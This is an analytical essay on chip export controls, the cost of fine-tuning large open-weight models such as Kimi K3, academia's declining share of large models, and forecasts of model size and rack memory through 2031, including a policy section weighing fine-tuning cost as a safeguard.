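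In December 2024 the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory sold separately, including stacks that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea with American technology. This mainly affects Chinese companies that want to build their own accelerators. Memory already mounted beside a processor falls under the rules for the finished chip.

US rules on exporting finished chips to China have changed several times. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, which halted sales, and that summer it agreed to let them resume. In January 2026 it began to consider exports of the much faster H200 case by case, while the newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, remained off limits. Later limits on serving Chinese customers also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips they couldn't buy.

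Chinese companies have published the largest open-weight models despite these controls. According to the K3 model card, Moonshot AI ran some of its tests on H20s instead of the H100s that one test officially calls for. The card doesn't reveal which chips Moonshot used to train K3. None of this proves that the controls have failed, since Chinese developers might have built larger models, or built them sooner, with better hardware.

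The controls seem to have had a clearer effect on how many people Chinese companies can serve. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups when K3 launched, and according to Interconnected, the company almost certainly needs other providers to meet demand. Publishing the parameters lets foreign companies run K3 on hardware that Moonshot can't get, and the new licence lets Moonshot share in their revenue. If Moonshot published the parameters partly for this reason, China's chip shortage has helped make large models available everywhere else. A worse shortage could have the opposite effect by leaving Chinese companies unable to train the next generation of models.

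US officials have also discussed several ways to restrict the use of Chinese models in the US. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would clearly allow a ban on downloading open weights, because a download may count as information rather than a business transaction. The K3 licence weakens that protection for American hosts, because a host that signs a contract with Moonshot is plainly doing business with a Chinese company. The government could therefore block the deal under existing rules on technology from "foreign adversary" countries, or put Moonshot on a sanctions list.

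An American university could therefore lose access to K3 through a service like Tinker while a copy on its own server kept working. A Chinese university has Moonshot's permission to fine-tune K3 but may struggle to get enough accelerators. Amazon's Ergo gives American organisations an alternative if the rules tighten. *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model* (Moore, 2026) links the launch to worries about such a crackdown.

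### Universities' shrinking share of large models

Besiroglu and colleagues found that as industry moved ahead of academia in computing power, academic-only teams became less common in research that needs a lot of computing, especially research on the large general-purpose models that others adapt. They expect academics to play a smaller part in improving these models and checking companies' claims about them.

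*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* reports that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024.

These figures measure who builds models. The divide is narrower for adapting them, because academics can download K3 or train an adapter on a shared service. Open weights help less when the research question is about a closed model. A researcher can't learn by fine-tuning K3 how further training changes GPT-5.5, for example whether it forgets facts or becomes less honest. OpenAI is also closing the fine-tuning service that might eventually have supported GPT-5.5.

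Businesses more commonly worry about depending on a supplier. OpenAI gave its customers six to eight months' notice of most of these changes. That is enough time to rewrite a prompt, but it may not be enough to collect new training data, train another model and have clinicians or lawyers check it. The customers who benefited most from fine-tuning lose the most, because a prompt is a poor substitute for it in their work.

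Large companies have an advantage at nearly every step. They can negotiate private access to closed models, sign long contracts for accelerators and employ people to move projects between suppliers. The K3 licence partly offsets this, because its extra conditions apply to large sellers and not to small companies using the model. But if hosts raise their prices to cover Moonshot's share, small customers without their own hardware will also pay more.

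### Is the high cost also a safeguard?

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. A serious disadvantage of wider access is that further training can weaken or remove this behaviour, sometimes by accident. A company that runs its own fine-tuning service can test for this, but nobody can impose such a test on a model that people have downloaded. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including violence, harassment and advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model if it fails too often.

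Some people see the cost of fine-tuning as a protection. If only a few organisations can retrain the most capable models, fewer people can misuse them, and those who try have to rent a lot of hardware from companies that know who their customers are. This argument becomes stronger as open-weight models become more capable, because they could be used to do more harm.

The cost of retraining large models is a poor safeguard against misuse. It screens people by money rather than intent, so it excludes many university safety researchers but hardly slows a well-funded criminal group or a hostile government. It has also become a weak barrier, because adapters have brought many kinds of retraining within an individual's budget and most of the methods for making it cheaper are already public.

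Safety researchers also need access to models, because they have to retrain them to learn how well safeguards survive further training and to develop safeguards that last longer. A company that offers its model only as a closed service can allow some of this work under supervision. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend this kind of supervised access, with conditions agreed between the company and outside researchers, as well as publicly funded computing for safety research.

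There is a strong case for owners of closed models to offer more supervised access, which would give researchers much of what they need while letting the owners check the results. For open-weight models, the important decision is the developer's choice whether to publish the weights. After publication, expensive memory may delay misuse for a while, but it also delays legitimate work at hospitals and universities.

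## How the gap may change by 2031

Vladimir Nesov, who writes online about AI hardware and model scaling, expects the largest models to grow from about 10 trillion total parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028 and 1.4 quadrillion in 2031. The 2031 figure is 500 times the size of Kimi K3. If somebody published a 240-trillion-parameter model, training an adapter for it would take hundreds of chips, while K3 needs a single server. But the 2028 forecast relies on an Nvidia rack that may not ship until that year, and Nvidia is considering giving each chip much less memory than it announced.

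### How Nesov reaches his figures

Nesov starts from the time a GPU takes to read all of its memory. A B200 has 192 GB and reads 8 TB per second, so this takes 24 milliseconds. He wants the model to write up to 80 tokens per second for each user. Current software predicts a few tokens ahead and checks them together, and he assumes each pass through the model yields three tokens. A pass can therefore take at most 3 ÷ 80 seconds, or 37.5 milliseconds.

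A model that is too large for one rack can span several, with each rack holding a block of consecutive layers. Every request then visits the racks in turn. Nesov gives half of each rack's memory to parameters and half to users' caches. At each rack, a request waits while the GPUs read the parameters, which takes half of a full reading. Reading the caches adds another half in total, however many racks there are, because each rack handles only a fraction of the requests at a time. This gives

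time per pass = (number of racks + 1) × time for a full reading ÷ 2

With B200s, two racks take 36 milliseconds and three take 48, so the model can span two. Each rack has about 14 TB of memory, and at 4 bits per parameter the largest possible model is

parameters = racks × memory per rack × ½ × 8 ÷ bits per parameter

= 2 × 14 trillion bytes × ½ × 8 ÷ 4 = 28 trillion

Memory speed affects the limit as much as capacity does. A rack of B300s has 20 TB, but its memory is no faster, so reading all of it takes 36 milliseconds and the model has to fit in one rack. That lowers the limit to 20 trillion parameters. Rubin's faster memory allows a model to span four racks, which raises the limit to 83 trillion parameters.

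Nesov expects developers to use much of this room, because extra experts improve a model at little cost until the memory runs out.

The computing power available for training sets the number of active parameters. Nesov assumes three months of training at 40% of the chips' top speed. He expects the power devoted to one training run to rise from 300 megawatts for the models of 2026 to 3 gigawatts for those of 2028, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ operations. For a model with 30 times as many total as active parameters, he takes the best ratio to be 240 training tokens per active parameter. At six operations per active parameter per token,

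active parameters = √(2 × 10²⁸ ÷ (6 × 240)) ≈ 3.7 trillion

Such a model would need about 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the 200 trillion unique tokens that Nesov thinks a developer can collect. He splits the shortfall evenly, so the developer trains on the data 2.1 times and makes the model 2.1 times larger. That brings it to 7.9 trillion active and about 240 trillion total parameters.

| Year | Training operations | Active parameters | Total parameters | Most the racks allow |
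|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20 to 27 trillion |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 1.7 quadrillion |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 2.9 quadrillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 1.4 quadrillion | at least 2.9 quadrillion |

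Even the starting point is a guess, because Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude Mythos 5, which Nesov identifies with his 10-trillion-parameter model. Li's central estimate for the related Claude Fable 5 is about a third as large, although his range includes 10 trillion.

### Objections to the forecast

The jump from 30 to 240 trillion parameters comes mostly from a change in sparsity, the ratio of total to active parameters. Nesov uses a ratio of 8 up to 2027 and 30 from 2028, when he expects racks to have room for it. With a ratio of 8 in 2028, his method would give about 75 trillion parameters. A ratio of 30 is only slightly above K3's 27, but Nesov accepts that high sparsity helps less when data is scarce, because sparser models need more training text for each active parameter.

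Models could also become much sparser than he assumes. In an online comment, Chajdas suggests that models with more than 20 trillion parameters might use 0.1% or less of them for each token. At 0.1%, a 240-trillion-parameter model would have 240 billion active parameters and need far less computing power to train. Chajdas also thinks planned AI chips may be poorly suited to the training methods used a year from now, which would undermine any forecast based on today's racks.

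Another reader objected to Nesov's assumption, also made in the Chinchilla study, that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant as training runs grow. Under a newer scaling law called Farseer, the ratio rises with computing power, which favours smaller models trained on more data. Nesov replied that the Farseer experiments used at most about 3 × 10²¹ operations, millions of times fewer than the runs in question. Data is short under either law, which limits how much the choice affects model size. If the best ratio were twice as high, Nesov's rule for sharing out the shortfall would make the 2028 model only 16% smaller.

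The supply of data matters more, and in this forecast a shortage unexpectedly makes models larger. A developer with 900 trillion unique tokens in 2028 would need only about 112 trillion total parameters, less than half of Nesov's figure. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, an older forecast, estimates that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens will be available by 2030, including images, video and some repetition. Nesov's 2031 model would train on about 780 trillion tokens, counting repeats, near the bottom of that range. His even split of the shortfall is also based on a loose reading of one paper. A developer who repeated the data more often instead would end up with the smaller model.

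Customers may also refuse to pay for models this large. Nesov estimates that the 2028 model would cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $46 per million output tokens to run. Selling it at $14 and $70 would leave a gross margin of 70%, and those prices are only 1.4 times what Anthropic charges for Mythos 5. He suggests prices of $30 and $150 for the 2031 model. He assumes long-term rental prices, including $3.30 an hour for a B300 in a rack, while the short-term price in late November 2026 was $10.85. If scarce memory keeps rents high, the largest models will be harder to sell.

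*Ways to think about token pricing* describes some customers who can already do their work with a small, old model that runs on a phone, and others who get better results from the most expensive model available. Nobody knows how many will pay for the best model, and companies could distil their largest models instead of selling them.

### Memory on the next accelerators

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*, Nvidia showed Rubin Ultra in March 2026 as a package of four processor dies with 1 TB of HBM4E memory. The article also says Nvidia planned to put 144 packages in a new rack called Kyber. That would have given one rack 147 TB, seven times as much as a Rubin rack. Nesov assumed 110 TB to allow for shorter memory stacks.

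By July, SemiAnalysis had reported that the Kyber rack would not ship until 2028 because manufacturers were struggling with the large circuit board that connects its GPUs. Nvidia had also replaced the four-die package with a two-die one and dropped a stopgap that joined two ordinary racks after its largest customers objected to running them as one machine. Nvidia responded, "Our roadmap is intact," but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) points out that this could refer to a roadmap Nvidia had already changed. Tu's *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (2026) reports that suppliers in Taiwan did not expect a delay to alter Nvidia's plans for its chips.

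The memory on each package may shrink too. In August, The Information reported that Nvidia was already testing two of the smaller configurations it has been considering, with 192 and 256 GB (relayed in Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*). In September, Wang reported a move towards eight-die stacks (*Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, 2026). Nvidia could still adjust the design before the launch in the second half of 2027, according to 권 (*HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, 2026).

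| Rack | GPU packages | Memory per package | Memory per rack | Parameters in four racks, half-filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, 2026 | 72 | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | 83 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra in Kyber, as Nesov assumed | 144 | 768 GB | 110 TB | 442 trillion |
| Two-die Rubin Ultra in Kyber | 144 | 384 GB | 55 TB | 221 trillion |
| Two-die Rubin Ultra in an ordinary rack | 72 | 384 GB | 27.6 TB | 110 trillion |
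| The same, with eight-die stacks | 72 | 256 GB | 18.4 TB | 74 trillion |

Nesov allows about a year for companies to install enough of a new rack. If Kyber ships in 2028, that year's models will have to run on ordinary racks, four of which hold at most 110 trillion parameters. A model with 240 trillion parameters could not run on them at his target speed, but one with 75 trillion, the size his method gives at the lower sparsity, would fit. In late 2025, Nesov expected large numbers of Kyber racks only in late 2028 or 2029.

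A cut in memory per chip would limit the largest models less than the delay would. Shorter memory stacks with the same bandwidth take less time to read, so a model can span more racks. At Rubin's current bandwidth, six racks of 192 GB packages would hold the same 83 trillion parameters as four racks of 288 GB packages. The owner would have to buy 50% more racks, and anyone with a single server would have less memory.

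Feynman, Nvidia's generation after Rubin, is due in 2028. SemiAnalysis described plans for a Feynman system that links 1,152 GPUs across several racks, and Nesov's forecasts for 2029 onwards depend on such systems. HardverFokusz.hu's *Saját NVHBM memóriát fejleszt az NVIDIA* (2026) reports that Feynman will use a custom memory with 30% more bandwidth than HBM4E and 15% lower power consumption, but doesn't give the memory's capacity. Nesov guesses that eight linked racks will have about 590 TB of memory in the first year.

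AMD could put pressure on Nvidia to keep memory capacity high. Its MI455X fits three memory stacks along each side of a processor die where Nvidia fits two, which makes room for twelve stacks of 36 GB each, or 432 GB. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin, Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design, Spec Issues* repeats rumours that AMD's next chip, the MI500, will have HBM4E in the second half of 2027. The successors to Google's Ironwood may not gain as much memory as earlier generations did. TrendForce found that some unnamed cloud companies were considering less HBM for the next chips they design themselves, according to 华尔街见闻's *机构：英伟达评估下调Rubin Ultra HBM配置，或将不限于12Hi HBM4E*. TrendForce also reported that Nvidia would halve the ordinary memory on its Vera Rubin modules, which would leave less room for offloading.

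### Three scenarios for 2028

Nesov's forecast covers the largest models anywhere, most of which are closed. Each scenario below instead gives a size for the largest open-weight model in 2028:

- **Nesov's growth.** A developer publishes a model with 240 trillion parameters.
- **Growth with rack memory.** Open-weight models keep filling the same share of a rack as K3 does. A Kyber rack with 55 TB has 2.7 times the memory of a Rubin rack, so the largest has about 7.5 trillion parameters.
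- **Near today's size.** The largest still has 2.8 trillion.

The calculation assumes the same proportions as K3, which needs about 0.56 bytes per parameter to store the model and 0.72 to train a rank-16 adapter, excluding activations. Adapters are proportionally smaller for larger matrices, so the 0.72 figure is probably a little high for the bigger models.

If memory is still expensive, each chip has 256 GB and rents for $10.85 an hour, the late-2026 price of a B300. If memory is cheap, each chip has 384 GB and rents for $3.30 an hour, Nesov's figure. The adapter job takes 70 hours on whole eight-chip servers, as the K2.6 job did, assuming faster chips make up for the larger models.

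| Largest open-weight model | Chips to store it, dear / cheap | Chips to train an adapter, dear / cheap | Rent for the job, dear / cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 trillion | 525 / 350 | 675 / 450 | $516,000 / $105,000 |
| 7.5 trillion | 17 / 11 | 22 / 15 | $18,200 / $3,700 |
| 2.8 trillion | 7 / 5 | 8 / 6 | $6,100 / $1,800 |

If memory is expensive, only large companies and national programmes could afford the job at 240 trillion parameters. If memory is cheap, a well-funded start-up could also afford it, but a university group would still need a public allocation. A shared service would help less than it does now. Tinker's prices roughly follow active parameters, so scaling up its $1,600 price for K3.1 Pro gives about $120,000 for the hospital's final run.

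A university group could pay for an adapter in either of the other scenarios, even with expensive memory. The final run for the 7.5-trillion-parameter model would cost about $4,300 on a shared service. An individual with $500 would have to choose a smaller model in every scenario. With expensive memory, eight chips would barely hold K3 and its rank-16 adapter, so a careful user would choose a lower rank or rent a second server.

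The differences are larger for a hospital that has to own its hardware. It would need one server for the smallest model, three for the middle one and 85 for the largest. At the 2026 price of about $500,000 per server, those 85 would cost more than $42 million.

Of the three scenarios, the most likely for open-weight models seems to be that they grow in step with rack memory. Moonshot nearly tripled the size of its largest model between 2025 and 2026, so a similar increase over the next two years would be slower growth. Nesov's scenario requires Kyber to arrive early enough and a developer to use gigawatts of power for training and then release the weights.

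### What one server could do in 2031

The forecasts for 2031 are too uncertain for a similar table, but the memory of one eight-chip server gives a threshold to compare them with. If memory per Nvidia GPU keeps growing by about 32% a year, a chip will have about 1.15 TB in 2031, and a server could train an adapter for a model with nearly 13 trillion parameters. If memory stays at 288 GB per chip, the limit will be 3.2 trillion parameters, barely more than K3 has.

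The largest open-weight model can therefore more than quadruple in size by 2031 without requiring a second server, but only if memory per chip grows as fast as it once did. Nesov's 1.4-quadrillion-parameter model would need about 1,600 of the Feynman chips he expects.

### Signs to watch for

| Date | What to watch | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | xAI's promised release of Grok 5 | A model with 6 trillion parameters would show that sizes are growing again. Another delay or a smaller model would favour sizes near today's. |
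| First half of 2027 | Nvidia's final memory for Rubin Ultra | 384 GB would point to easier supply, and 256 GB or less to continued shortage. |
| July 2027 | The largest open-weight model a year after K3 | About 5 trillion parameters or more would fit growth with rack memory. |
| End of 2027 | The largest disclosed model of any kind | Nesov expects about 30 trillion. If none exceeds 10 trillion, 240 trillion in 2028 becomes very unlikely. |
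| Middle of 2028 | Kyber racks in customers' data centres | Without large numbers of them, Nesov's 2028 model has to wait until at least 2029. |

Erdil's forecast of less than ten-fold growth can also be checked in mid-2028. The sizes of closed models may still be unknown on these dates, so prices will be a useful second sign. If companies charge well above Mythos 5's $10 and $50 per million tokens for their best models and demand holds up, there will be a market for very large models.
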